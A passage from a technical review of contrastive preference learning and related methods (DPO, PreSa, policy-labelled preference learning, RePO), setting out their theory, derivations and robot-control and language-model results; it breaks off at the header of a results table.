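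*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this for language models that write one token at a time. Every token-level reward function has a counterpart that predicts the same preferences and is an optimal advantage function, so restricting the learner to advantages excludes no pattern of preferences. The restriction does exclude scores that don't show which action is right.

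### What the theory guarantees

Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers the optimal policy if it receives unlimited preferences generated by the regret model. This policy is optimal for the annotator's reward in the maximum-entropy sense, so it keeps the amount of randomness set by α.

The proof uses the fact that the average loss is lowest only when the predicted probability matches the true frequency of choices for every pair. Because σ gives different probabilities for different inputs, the learned and true advantages must produce the same difference between any two segments. If two segments differ only in their last action, everything else cancels, so the learned advantages of those two actions differ by the true amount. The learned advantages in that state can therefore be wrong only by a shared constant, which must be zero because the learned and true action probabilities each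 sum to one.

The published proof reaches this conclusion by summing over all possible last actions, a step that is exact for longer segments only when γ = 1. The theorem does not depend on this step, because comparing segments that differ in one action gives the same conclusion for any positive γ.

Even a perfectly learned policy has a loss above zero when annotators' choices are noisy. If annotators choose the preferred segment in the two-step example 83 per cent of the time, the average loss on that pair cannot fall below 0.45. The noise is also needed to keep the implied advantages finite. If annotators never contradicted themselves, making the policy more extreme would always lower the loss, and the advantages would grow without limit. The identifiability result for regret also covers perfectly consistent labels, but only because it concerns which actions are optimal and not how large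 the advantages are.

The theorem relies on strong assumptions. The labels must cover all possible segments, and each comparison must be repeated often enough to show how frequently people choose each side. A real dataset covers only a tiny share of the possible segments, so many different policies reach the same loss. The annotators must judge by regret with logistic noise, which the people in the delivery study did only approximately. The network must also be able to represent the optimal policy, and training must find it.

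CPL also assumes that the trainer knows the annotator's discount factor, γ. In the two-step example, if the second step counted half as much as the first, the predicted preference would be 0.79 instead of 0.83. Hejna and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation because it would be hard to tell annotators what discounting to use. They suggest that a future version could learn γ from the data.

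*Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a related theorem for single actions. The theorem assumes that people compare two actions in the same state by their maximum-entropy Q*, that the pairs cover all actions evenly, and that the policy has a separate parameter for each action. Under these assumptions, the best-fitting policy is the maximum-entropy optimum. Comparing the actions by Q* is equivalent to comparing them by advantage, because V* is the same for both.

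Hejna and colleagues also prove that, with any amount of data, CPL learns a consistent advantage function, meaning one that is the optimal advantage for some reward function. The proof uses α log π as the reward. Under that reward, a policy π′ scores −α · KL(π′ ‖ π) in each state, which is never positive and is zero only when π′ equals π, so π is optimal. For example, if α = 1 and a policy chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, it is optimal for rewards of −0.51 and −0.92.

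The proof of this guarantee uses only the fact that CPL trains a policy, so the guarantee also holds for an untrained network with random weights. Consistency rules out scores that contradict one another, but it doesn't show that the implied reward resembles the annotator's; the trainer still depends on the labels for that.

### The regret in CPL is not the regret in the human studies

The human studies defined regret with ordinary optimal values, as Knox and colleagues had proposed, but CPL uses advantages that include a bonus for randomness (entropy). Under the ordinary definition, an optimal action has an advantage of 0, however many equally good alternatives there are. With the entropy bonus, the advantage is α log π*, so two equally good actions each get −0.69α and four each get −1.39α.

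As a result, the two definitions can score optimal behaviour differently. Suppose one clip shows a robot taking two optimal steps across an open room, where four moves are equally good each time. Another shows it taking two optimal steps along a corridor, where only one move is possible. Ordinary regret is zero for both clips, so the predicted preference is 50 per cent. With α = 1, the entropy-adjusted version predicts that people choose the corridor 94 per cent of the time, only because the robot had no alternatives there. It seems unlikely that anyone judges this way. With continuous actions, a probability density can exceed 1, so an action's entropy-adjusted advantage can also be positive, which ordinary optimal advantages never are.

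The gap shrinks as α falls. Haarnoja and colleagues show that V* approaches the value of the single best action as α goes to zero, which brings back the ordinary definition. With α = 0.1, the predicted preference for the corridor drops to 57 per cent. But a small α also requires the extreme probability ratios described above.

Neither the delivery study nor its follow-ups tested the entropy-adjusted version. The simulated annotators in Hejna and colleagues' main experiments used that version, so their labels matched CPL's assumption, and the results do not show how much the difference between the two definitions would hurt CPL's performance with human labels. The human evidence for regret supports CPL only to the extent that the two definitions predict similar preferences.

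When both options are single actions in the same state and nothing follows them, the definitions agree because V* cancels and Q* is the immediate reward. Most preference data for language models have this form.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) for language models shortly before CPL appeared. They started from the optimal policy for the KL-penalised objective and solved its formula for the reward:

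r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The term with Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model. Replacing π* with the policy in training gives the DPO loss:

−log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))).

An answer's score is β times the logarithm of how much more likely it has become since training began. In the email example, if annotators choose the polite answer 73 per cent of the time, minimising the average loss gives that answer a probability of 73 per cent for β = 1 and 99.3 per cent for β = 0.2, the same as under the standard two-stage recipe. In theory, DPO and the two-stage recipe produce the same policy, so any difference between them must come from limited data, imperfect networks or incomplete optimisation.

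As in CPL, a pair has more influence when the policy's scores make its label less probable. Rafailov and colleagues found this weighting important because, without it, raising the probability of the preferred answer and lowering that of the other could make the language model degenerate.

Hejna and colleagues show how DPO follows from CPL. They treat a whole answer as a segment with one action and start both answers from the same prompt. No later state follows, so A* = r − V*, and V* is the same for both answers. The difference in regret is therefore just the difference in reward. They also replace the bonus for randomness with the KL penalty, which changes the identity to

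A* = β log(π*/π_ref).

Substituting this into the preference model gives the DPO loss. Without a reference policy, the result would be the basic CPL loss for a single step, which is the same as DPO with a reference policy that gives every answer equal probability.

The score for longer segments can also include the reference policy. It then becomes the discounted sum of α log(π/π_ref) over the steps, and the loss is a multi-step version of DPO. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) uses this form to learn from preferences. Unlike DPO, this form assumes that annotators measure regret against the best policy that stays close to π_ref, rather than the best policy overall. Hejna and colleagues suggest this might happen when people see only a fixed set of behaviours and do not imagine much beyond them, but they offer no evidence from human judgements.

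A language model actually chooses tokens one at a time, and Rafailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that DPO remains valid on that description. They add up the rewards for all the tokens in an answer. Each step contributes its log-ratio plus the value of the current state minus the value of the next, so the values in the middle cancel and the total is

V*(prompt) + Σ β log(π*(token)/π_ref(token)).

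V*(prompt) then cancels between the two answers. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the remaining sum equals what DPO computes for the whole answer. The loss is therefore the same whether the whole answer or each token counts as an action.

This derivation starts from partial return, while the one through CPL starts from regret. Both arrive at DPO because the two models of human judgement coincide for complete answers to the same prompt. The cancellation also requires that each token fully determines the next state, which is true while the model is writing but not when a user replies mid-conversation.

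Under the token-level interpretation, each token's log-ratio is an advantage, even though people labelled only whole answers. Rafailov and colleagues looked for signs of this in a 2.8-billion-parameter model they had trained with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the entry-level position to a management one. The token scores changed mainly at the false statements. The example was hand-picked, and the researchers call for larger studies.

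### The link to contrastive learning

The term "contrastive" connects CPL to a statistical method more than a decade older. In *Noise-contrastive estimation*, Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010) fit models whose probabilities do not automatically sum to one. Instead of computing the normalising constant, they trained a logistic regression to distinguish the real data from artificial noise. They showed that, with enough data, this recovers the right parameters.

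Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, studied the method for models that predict an output y from an input x, such as the next word from the preceding text. In the version closest to CPL, the model has to rank the real output above several noise samples. With one noise sample the loss is

−log σ(s̄(x,y_real) − s̄(x,y_noise)), where s̄ = s − log p_N.

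Here s is the model's score and p_N is the probability of drawing that output as noise. CPL has the same form, but its score is the discounted sum of α log π and it does not correct for the noise probability. DPO with β = 1 matches the formula more closely, since log π is the score and π_ref takes the place of the noise distribution.

Ma and Collins prove that the ranking version recovers the correct probabilities with any number of noise samples, even when the normalising constant varies across inputs. A version that classifies each output separately as real or noise works only if the constant is the same for all inputs. Ranking avoids this requirement because any term that depends only on the input x cancels, just as Z(x) does in DPO.

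*Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) introduced InfoNCE, a widely used loss of the same kind that trains a network to identify the one positive example in a set of N examples. Hejna and colleagues obtain a sum of such losses when annotators rank several segments instead of comparing two. Each segment in turn is the positive example, and the segments ranked below it are the negatives. Suppose the policy gives three ranked segments probabilities of 0.30, 0.06 and 0.04, with α = 1 and no discounting. The probability that the first segment is ranked above the other two is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75, and the probability that the second is ranked above the third is 0.06/0.10 = 0.60. The whole ranking therefore has probability 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45, and the loss is −ln 0.45 ≈ 0.80.

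*Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (2024) starts with an InfoNCE-style loss for any number of answers with numerical rewards. This loss reduces to DPO's when there are only two answers and all the weight goes to the one with the higher reward.

These methods can learn different things even though they share a formula. In noise-contrastive estimation, the positive examples come from one source and the negatives from another, and the fitted model reproduces the source of the positives. Training DPO with β = 1 on pairs in which a person wrote every winner and the reference policy wrote every loser would ideally produce a model that imitates the human writers, regardless of how a judge would rate individual answers. In CPL, both segments can come from the same policy, and only the annotator's label makes one of them positive. CPL's guarantee therefore depends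 on the regret model being right, which noise-contrastive estimation does not require.

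## CPL against reward modelling in control tasks

In 2023, Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on robot control, mostly with simulated annotators who judged by regret. Those tests show how well CPL learns when its central assumption roughly holds. Only a smaller test used human choices.

The main experiments used six tasks from MetaWorld, a collection of simulated jobs for a robot arm. The arm had to pick an object out of a bin, press a button, open a door, open a drawer, slide a plate and sweep an object into a hole.

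### Recordings and labels

For each task, Hejna and colleagues trained a half-competent policy and recorded 2,500 attempts of 250 steps each, with random noise added to the motor commands. The success rate in the recordings ranged from 16 per cent for the button task to 60 per cent for the drawer task. They then cut random 64-step segments from the recordings.

The researchers labelled the segments by training an expert policy that always succeeded and using its value estimates to calculate each segment's regret. They marked the segment with less regret as preferred. Several ways of calculating regret are equivalent in theory but gave conflicting labels in practice, so the researchers chose the one that usually agreed best with the others. The resulting labels only approximate the regret model. The researchers also modified the tasks to get good labels, for instance by letting the policy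 observe the position of the goal, so the success rates are not comparable with those in other MetaWorld papers.

The sparse dataset paired off 20,000 segments for 10,000 comparisons. The dense dataset had only 2,500 segments but compared each with every other, for about 3.1 million comparisons. A team of annotators is unlikely to make that many, although a perfectly consistent person could produce the same ranking with roughly 25,000 well-chosen comparisons. Each dataset had two versions, one that gave the policy the positions of the arm and objects as numbers and one that gave it 64×64-pixel images.

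The policy output the mean of a normal distribution with fixed variance, so the log-probability of a recorded motor command depends only on its squared distance from that output. The CPL loss therefore pulls the policy's commands towards those in the preferred segment and pushes them away from those in the rejected one. The researchers weighted the pull twice as heavily as the push to keep the policy near commands that occur in the data. Before applying the loss, they trained the policy to imitate all the segments.

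### The competing methods

CPL was compared mainly with P-IQL, which first trains a reward model on the preference pairs, assuming that people judge by partial return. It then runs Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), an offline reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns from recorded data without trying out actions. IQL estimates values from the recorded actions alone and gives more weight to outcomes above its current estimate than to those below it. The policy then learns to imitate the recorded actions, most strongly those with a high estimated advantage. P-IQL learns four functions (a reward, Q, V and a policy), while CPL learns only the policy.

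With regret-based labels, P-IQL treats an approximate advantage as a reward. Hejna and colleagues prove that this also does no harm in the maximum-entropy setting if the advantage is exact, and they expect such labels to help P-IQL. The labels therefore do not obviously disadvantage P-IQL, although errors in the estimated advantage can still worsen its performance.

The researchers also tried PPO with a learned reward model and a KL penalty. PPO had to be trained in the simulator, which took 3.84 million extra steps, 24 times as many as the dense dataset contains. Supervised fine-tuning, the simplest baseline, trained the policy to imitate all the segments and then only the preferred ones.

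### Success rates

The table gives success rates in per cent, with P-IQL first and CPL second.

| Task | Numbers, dense | Numbers, sparse | Images, dense | Images, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin picking | 70.6 / 80.0 | 75.0 / 83.2 | 83.7 / 80.0 | 80.0 / 78.5 |
| Button press | 16.2 / 24.5 | 19.5 / 29.8 | 22.1 / 27.5 | 27.2 / 31.3 |
| Door open | 69.0 / 80.0 | 79.0 / 77.9 | 68.0 / 73.6 | 74.8 / 70.2 |
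| Drawer open | 71.1 / 83.6 | 76.2 / 79.1 | 76.0 / 80.3 | 80.3 / 79.5 |
| Plate slide | 49.6 / 61.1 | 55.5 / 56.4 | 51.2 / 57.3 | 54.8 / 61.0 |
| Sweep into | 60.6 / 70.4 | 73.4 / 81.2 | 67.7 / 68.3 | 72.5 / 72.0 |
| Average | 56.2 / 66.6 | 63.1 / 67.9 | 61.5 / 64.5 | 64.9 / 65.4 |

CPL's advantage is clearest with numerical inputs and dense comparisons, where it won all six tasks and led by 10 points on average. With images and sparse comparisons, CPL and P-IQL practically tied. P-IQL did better with images than with numbers. The researchers suggest that this was because they randomly shifted the training images, which may have improved its value estimates.

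Supervised fine-tuning averaged 51 to 54 per cent across the four settings. Imitating only the best 5 per cent of recorded attempts, selected by their true reward, gave 49 per cent. CPL thus did more than copy the best behaviour in the recordings. PPO averaged about 60 per cent with numerical inputs, despite its extra practice. It was very sensitive to the size of the KL penalty, so difficulty in tuning may partly explain its score.

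Each result comes from three or four training runs, and the reported spread reaches 9 points, so a gap of a few points on a single task is weak evidence that one method is better. The scoring rule may also favour CPL. The researchers averaged success over neighbouring checkpoints and over runs, then reported the highest point of the averaged curve. They note that supervised methods such as CPL easily overfit when training continues too long, but the reported scores leave out any decline after the peak. With a real robot, somebody would need test runs to find out when to stop training.

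### Why more comparisons per segment help

Hejna and colleagues suggest that CPL gains more than P-IQL from dense comparisons because these contain more informative pairs. In the table, however, CPL's average was slightly lower on the dense datasets than on the sparse ones, and its lead grew because P-IQL's average fell further. The dense datasets also contained only an eighth as many segments, so the table does not isolate the effect of denser comparisons.

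A better-controlled experiment held the number of segments at 5,000 and raised the number of comparisons per segment from 2 to 16. CPL improved on every task except the plate-sliding one, while P-IQL changed less and sometimes got worse.

The loss may explain CPL's improvement. Each comparison makes all 64 actions in a segment more likely or all of them less likely, so if a middling segment is compared only once, with an excellent one, even its good actions become less likely. When it is compared with 16 others, it is preferred in some comparisons but not in others, so the effects partly cancel, while actions in the best segments are still consistently made more likely.

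P-IQL may have declined because its reward model no longer fitted its labels well. On the door task, the reward model's training loss was near zero with 2 comparisons per segment but ended at about 0.16 with 16. This happened because Hejna and colleagues had tuned its settings for 10,000 comparisons and left them unchanged for 80,000. Longer training might have closed part of the gap. They reasonably treat the extra tuning as a drawback of P-IQL, but needing more tuning is different from being unable to use the additional labels.

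### Computing costs

CPL also took less compute to train. On images, 200,000 steps on one GPU took 10.2 hours for CPL and 16.5 for P-IQL. CPL had 2.1 million parameters, and P-IQL had 9.6 million.

The time CPL saves depends partly on the experimental set-up. CPL's loss covers whole segments, so a batch of 48 pairs contains 6,144 images. Hejna and colleagues list the memory this requires as a limitation. They used the same batch size for every method, even where a method did not need whole segments, so P-IQL might have run faster with smaller batches in its reinforcement learning stage.

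### A test with human preferences

A test with human preferences used D4RL, a standard collection of recordings from simulated robots, and existing human labels for a walking robot (Walker) and a one-legged hopping robot (Hopper). There were 100 preferences for each "medium-expert" dataset, which mixes mediocre and expert behaviour, and 500 for each "medium-replay" dataset, which contains what a policy did while it was still learning.

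CPL needed more than these few labels, so the researchers first trained a model to predict which of two whole segments the person would prefer, then used its predictions to label many more pairs. This model is an extra learned component whose mistakes affect the policy, although it is not a reward model in the usual sense because it does not score individual actions.

The scores below are scaled so that 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches an expert. Preference Transformer combines IQL with a reward model built on the transformer, the type of network used in most language models.

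| Dataset | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium-expert | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

CPL clearly outperformed reward modelling on one dataset but did much worse on the Walker replay data. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the Walker labels do not follow regret, because the researchers who produced them said that a single person made the choices using rules planned in advance. This could explain the poor result, since CPL assumes that preferences follow regret, but they did not check how well regret predicts those choices. The preference predictor or the poor quality of the recorded behaviour could also be responsible.

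High scores on D4RL are weak evidence of learning from preferences, because offline reinforcement learning can do well there even with wrong rewards. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, mostly avoid the benchmark because of this problem, which is known as the survival instinct. It can appear in MetaWorld too. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, trained policies on their own MetaWorld recordings with a reward of zero for every action. These policies scored 57.5 on one pushing task, against 59.1 for their method with real preference labels, but on a sweeping task the scores were 29.0 and 78.5. CPL's MetaWorld experiments include a supervised fine-tuning baseline, which gives a partial check on this problem, but the D4RL comparison has no such baseline.

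### Adding a safety constraint

Preferences about how well a robot does its job may carry little information about whether it does the job safely. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (December 2025) therefore introduced PreSa, a method that combines the reference-policy version of CPL with labels marking each segment as safe or unsafe.

PreSa scores a segment by the discounted sum of β log(π/π_ref) over its steps and subtracts the average score of the segments in the data. The logistic function turns the result into a probability that the segment is safe, so a score 1.5 above the average gives a probability of 0.82. Training minimises the CPL loss while requiring an average probability of at least δ for the correct safety labels. The weight on the safety term rises while the policy violates this requirement and falls when the policy satisfies it.

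The threshold δ controls the balance between safety and reward. In a task where a drone flies in a circle, raising δ from 0.55 to 0.95 cut the safety cost from 2.21 to 0.72, where a cost below 1 counts as safe. Reward fell only from 0.60 to 0.54.

The main comparison method learned separate reward and cost models and then optimised a policy against them. Over four tasks from the BulletGym benchmark, PreSa's average cost was 0.29, compared with 1.71 for this method, but PreSa's reward was also lower, at 0.28 compared with 0.53. PreSa was unsafe on three of the ten tasks reported from another benchmark, SafetyGym, where it exceeded the cost limit.

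The simulated annotators in these tests compared segments by summed reward, not by regret. The paper justifies this on the grounds that rewards and optimal advantages lead to the same best policy. But the two can still favor different segments, as they did for the robot that walked away from its goal. The results suggest that CPL's loss can be useful when labels depart from the regret model, but they do not measure how much the mismatch lowers performance.

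A smaller experiment used human feedback on simulated driving to compare PreSa with baselines including ordinary CPL and a method with reward and cost models. CPL was trained on people's overall preferences, while PreSa learned from separate judgements of task completion and safety. Human evaluators, who did not know which method had produced each drive, judged 85 per cent of PreSa's drives safe, compared with 77 per cent for CPL and 63 per cent for the method with reward and cost models. CPL also scored slightly higher than that method on task completion. These results with real human labels are favourable to CPL, but they come from ten drives per method across three training runs, and the methods learned from different kinds of feedback.

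### Other work from 2026

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* cites CPL but does not include it in the main comparisons. Yang and colleagues first train networks on unlabelled recordings to predict which situations a policy will lead to. These networks also turn each segment into a vector. They then use the preferences to look for a task vector that is more similar to the vectors of preferred segments than to those of rejected ones, and the policy acts according to that vector.

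The loss is contrastive, like CPL's, but is derived from partial return. CPL both skips the reward model and assumes regret, and the experiments help separate these two ideas. With the same pretrained networks, a Bradley–Terry reward model led to an average return of 537 on tasks with a running robot called Cheetah and 714 on tasks with a four-legged robot, while the contrastive method reached 622 and 847. Skipping the reward model can therefore help even without the regret assumption.

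One of the baselines, DPPO, is a close relative of CPL. Hejna and colleagues had used its code for their D4RL tests and changed mainly the loss. DPPO did worse than LiRE, a method with a reward model, in three of four groups of simulated tasks. On a MetaWorld button task with human labels, DPPO succeeded 50 per cent of the time and LiRE 70 per cent. However, on two datasets for a robot hand that manipulates a pen, DPPO scored 76 and 75 while LiRE scored 5 and 14. These results are only indirect evidence about CPL, but they give no reason to expect either approach to do better on every task.

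*Preference-based Policy Optimization from Sparse-reward Offline Dataset*, a 2026 conference paper, builds on contrastive preference learning to handle recorded data in which rewards are rare. A value function learned from such data can overestimate the value of situations that the data hardly covers, so the method trains a policy without estimating values directly.

OPRIDE, by contrast, keeps the reward model so that it can use established offline reinforcement learning algorithms. It uses only 10 comparisons per task, whereas CPL's sparse MetaWorld datasets had 10,000. To choose the pairs, Yang and colleagues train several value functions and request a comparison of the two recordings whose difference in value varies most across those functions. On the sweeping task, this raised the score from 28.7 with randomly chosen pairs to 78.5, so the choice of pairs can matter a great deal when labels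 are scarce. Hejna and colleagues expect that CPL would benefit from better-chosen pairs too. OPRIDE's main results do not include CPL, and its scores measure something different from CPL's success rates and come from other recordings, so they do not show which method is better.

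## Regret when the compared behaviour was not optimal

CPL scores an action by its optimal advantage, Q* − V*, where Q* assumes that the best possible behaviour follows the action. But the recorded segments usually come from much weaker policies. In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) object that CPL treats every segment as if the optimal policy had produced it. They want the score to take into account which policy produced each segment.

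### Bad luck and bad policies

A poor outcome can result from chance in the environment or from the policy's mistakes. A learner that wrongly assumes one policy produced all its data must treat outcome differences caused by the policies as chance. Cho and colleagues call this problem likelihood mismatch.

Their illustration has two states. The optimal policy earns 20 from s₁, while a poorer policy earns 10 from s₂ and less from s₁. To complete the example, suppose s₁ is a room with a fragile cup, which the poorer policy always breaks, earning nothing, and that both policies earn 10 from s₂. If the poorer policy made three quarters of the recordings in s₁, the average result there is 5. A learner that assumes a single policy made all the recordings will attribute the mixed results in s₁ to chance, value s₁ at 5, and choose s₂. If it knows which policy made each recording, it can work out that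 s₁ is worth 20 under the optimal policy.

CPL doesn't average outcomes like this because it learns only from labels, so the damage depends on how annotators judge. Suppose an annotator compares two clips in which the poorer policy picks a room. An annotator who judges by optimal advantage gives the choice of s₁ a score of 0 and the choice of s₂ a score of 10 − 20 = −10, so CPL correctly learns to prefer s₁. An annotator who expects the poorer policy to carry on gives s₁ a score of 0 − 20 = −20 and s₂ a score of −10, so CPL would wrongly learn to prefer s₂.

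The objection is therefore partly a claim about people, but Cho and colleagues tested it only with simulated annotators. The closest human evidence is the small effect in the driving study. Dandekar and colleagues suggest that people may be thinking of the machine's current policy as they perceive it, their experience of similar machines, or a guess at the best such a machine could do. Only the first of these resembles what Cho and colleagues use, and someone watching a short clip may know little about how the policy behaves elsewhere.

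### Policy-labelled preference learning

Policy-labelled preference learning (PPL) replaces Q* with Q^μ, the expected total if the system takes the action and then follows the behaviour policy μ. The regret of an action becomes

regret = V*(s) − Q^μ(s,a).

Luck still doesn't affect the score, because Q^μ averages over the environment's possible outcomes. But unlike the optimal advantage, the score now includes the effect of mistakes that μ is likely to make later.

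To train a policy on this score, Cho and colleagues need to express Q^μ in terms of policies. They prove that

Q*(s,a) − Q^μ(s,a) = α · D(μ ‖ π*; s,a),

where D is the expected discounted sum of KL(μ ‖ π*) over the states that μ goes on to visit. The result is easiest to see when the reward is α log π*. As in the earlier consistency proof, μ then falls short of π* by α · KL(μ ‖ π*) in each state, and the gap is the sum of these shortfalls. Any other reward with the same optimal policy differs only by terms that depend on the states, and these cancel.

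Combining this with CPL's identity gives

−regret = α [log π*(a|s) − D(μ ‖ π*; s,a)].

Suppose α = 1, there is no discounting, and π* gives the recorded action a probability of 0.9. CPL's score is log 0.9 = −0.11. If one more step follows, where π* gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and μ gives each 0.5, then D is 0.51 and PPL's score is −0.11 − 0.51 = −0.62. If μ is optimal, D is zero and the two scores are equal.

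As in CPL, the policy in training, π, takes the place of π* in the loss. At each step, the difference between the two segments' scores gains an extra term,

−α D(μ_w ‖ π) + α D(μ_l ‖ π),

where μ_w and μ_l are the policies that produced the preferred and rejected segments. Cho and colleagues call this contrastive KL regularisation. It draws π towards μ_w and away from μ_l in the situations that follow each action.

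Summing PPL's regret over a segment counts the same mistake repeatedly, which few people would do when judging a clip. Suppose a robot takes four optimal steps and then one that loses 2 units of return, as μ always does at that point. CPL's regret for the segment is 2, but PPL's is 10, because the regret at each of the four earlier steps also includes the later loss.

PPL's practical algorithm reduces the repetition by averaging over the next L steps instead of summing. It also uses the rest of the segment as its only sample, because calculating D exactly would mean running μ afresh from every recorded step. With L = 0, PPL becomes CPL. When μ is not recorded, the PPL-deterministic variant assumes that μ would have taken the recorded actions with certainty. The extra term is then the average log-probability of the next L recorded actions, so each action in a segment counts between one and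 two times as much as it does in CPL.

### How PPL did on robot tasks

Cho and colleagues used the same six MetaWorld tasks as the CPL experiments. On the original CPL recordings with numerical inputs, PPL averaged 65.0 per cent success with dense comparisons and 63.1 with sparse ones, compared with 64.0 and 61.9 in their own runs of CPL. The recordings came from policies that failed about half the time, so likelihood mismatch should already have been a problem, but correcting for it raised success by only about one point.

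They then made new recordings, some from a policy that succeeded about 50 per cent of the time and some from a mixture of that policy and one that succeeded 20 per cent of the time. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over the six tasks. Fine-tuning here means imitating the preferred segments.

| Recordings | Comparisons | Fine-tuning | P-IQL | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
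| One policy | Dense | 58 | 63 | 51 | 68 |
| One policy | Sparse | 55 | 69 | 51 | 72 |
| Two policies | Dense | 43 | 52 | 34 | 57 |
| Two policies | Sparse | 44 | 58 | 40 | 66 |

PPL has the best average in every row, with about 6 per cent as many parameters as P-IQL. But P-IQL beat PPL in 10 of the 24 comparisons on individual tasks, including all four on the door task. Cho and colleagues noticed that PPL could earn the highest reward on that task while opening relatively few doors. They attribute this to a badly designed reward function.

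Mixing two policies increased PPL's lead over CPL from 17 to 23 points with dense comparisons and from 21 to 26 with sparse ones, so most of the lead was there before any mixing. The increase should have been much larger if CPL's main problem were that it doesn't account for the behaviour policy μ. On the single-policy recordings, PPL-deterministic, which uses no information about μ, did only slightly worse than PPL, so information about μ explains little of PPL's lead there. It mattered more with two policies, where PPL-deterministic did substantially worse than PPL.

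CPL's scores in the table are suspiciously low. It did worse than imitating the preferred segments in all four settings, and it succeeded only 1 per cent of the time on the bin-picking task with two policies and dense comparisons. The new recordings include what happened after each success, which the original code had cut, and Cho and colleagues warn that their labels may be noisier. Their listed hyperparameters also include a smaller network and no dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training to limit overfitting. Hejna and colleagues had found that dropout helped every method. PPL performed better under these conditions, which is useful, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of likelihood mismatch.

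The labels are another reason for doubt, because they came from the CPL labelling procedure. The simulated annotators therefore judged by optimal continuation, as CPL assumes, rather than by what μ would do next. This means PPL's better results cannot come from modelling the annotators more accurately. The extra KL term may simply be a good regulariser, a term added to the loss to stabilise training.

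In a separate test, PPL learned from scratch while collecting its own data, so the policy that produced each segment was always known. It used 9 per cent as many parameters as PEBBLE and performed about as well on five MetaWorld tasks, although PEBBLE has a reward model and starts with unsupervised pretraining. The results were quite sensitive to which segments were compared.

### Carrying the idea over to text

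*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* adapts PPL to language models in a method called Regret-based Preference Optimization (RePO). The paper shares authors with the PPL paper and appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. RePO is unrelated to an earlier method of the same name by Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), which is based on a simple function called ReLU.

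The original argument for PPL mostly does not apply in this setting, because each token fully determines the next state and bad luck therefore cannot be mistaken for a bad policy. The RePO researchers acknowledge this and instead justify regret by how people think. In their view, readers of an unfinished solution anticipate its continuation and compare it with what the writer could have done. The researchers support this with general work in psychology, not with an experiment on annotators.

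Let q be the prompt plus the text so far, o the next token, and μ the model that wrote the answer. The definition of regret is the same as in PPL, except that the values now include a KL penalty for leaving the reference policy instead of a bonus for randomness:

regret = V^{π*}(q) − Q^μ(q,o) = −α log(π*(o|q)/π_ref(o|q)) + α D(μ ‖ π*; q,o).

The log-ratio is DPO's score with the sign reversed. D again measures how far μ would stray from the optimal policy in the rest of the answer. For example, if α = 1, D = 0.51 and π* is twice as likely as π_ref to write the token, the regret is −0.69 + 0.51 = −0.18. Regret can be negative here because V^{π*} is the value of a policy that has to stay close to π_ref, and a single token can do better than that policy on average.

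### The estimator and what it changes

As with PPL, an exact calculation of D would require many fresh continuations from μ. RePO uses the recorded answer as its only continuation. For an answer of T tokens, the score of token t is

α [log(π(o_t)/π_ref(o_t)) + (1/(T−t)) Σ_{k>t} log(π(o_k)/μ(o_k))],

where each probability is conditional on the text before the token. The last token has no continuation, so only its log-ratio counts. The answer's score is the sum over its tokens, and the loss is −log σ of the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's.

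The formula looks quite different from DPO, but training changes only π. The probabilities under π_ref and μ are fixed. They affect the predicted preference, and so how strongly each pair influences training, but not how that influence is divided among the tokens of an answer. DPO weights all tokens equally, whereas the sum over later tokens in this formula gives later tokens more weight, because a token near the end appears in the continuation of every token before it. In an answer of five tokens, the weights are 1, 1.25, 1.58, 2.08 and 3.08. In an answer of 500 tokens, the last token has almost eight times the weight of the first.

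The simplified version, RePO_det, needs no record of μ. Like PPL-deterministic, it assumes that μ produced its answers with probability 1, which sets log μ to zero and leaves log π(o_k) in the sum. This keeps the token weights the same and removes only the adjustment that μ makes to each pair's influence, which helps explain why the two versions perform similarly. RePO_det is also the practical choice when the model that wrote the answers and the model in training tokenize text differently, because their probabilities then cannot be compared token by token.

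### How RePO compared with other losses

The main experiments trained two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base. For general chat, four other Qwen models each answered about 16,000 prompts from the public UltraFeedback collection. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini rated each answer from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The answer with the highest average rating became the preferred one, and one of the other three, chosen at random, became the rejected one.

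For mathematics, a Qwen model specialised in the subject wrote eight solutions to each training problem from GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH (harder competition problems). Each pair consisted of a correct and an incorrect solution. The total is about 69,000 pairs in the main text but 63,000 in an appendix.

The comparison included DPO and four related losses. IPO aims for a fixed gap between the log-ratios of the two answers. RPO adds an imitation term to DPO, and TDPO adds KL terms for individual tokens. KTO uses single answers labelled good or bad rather than pairs. It measures each answer against a reference point, an idea from prospect theory, which describes how people weigh gains and losses.

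Each cell in the table gives the 1.7B model's score, then the 4B model's. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard scores are the percentage of prompts on which a judge model preferred the trained model's answer to a standard one, with AlpacaEval 2 adjusted for length. GSM8K and MATH scores are the percentage of problems solved.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
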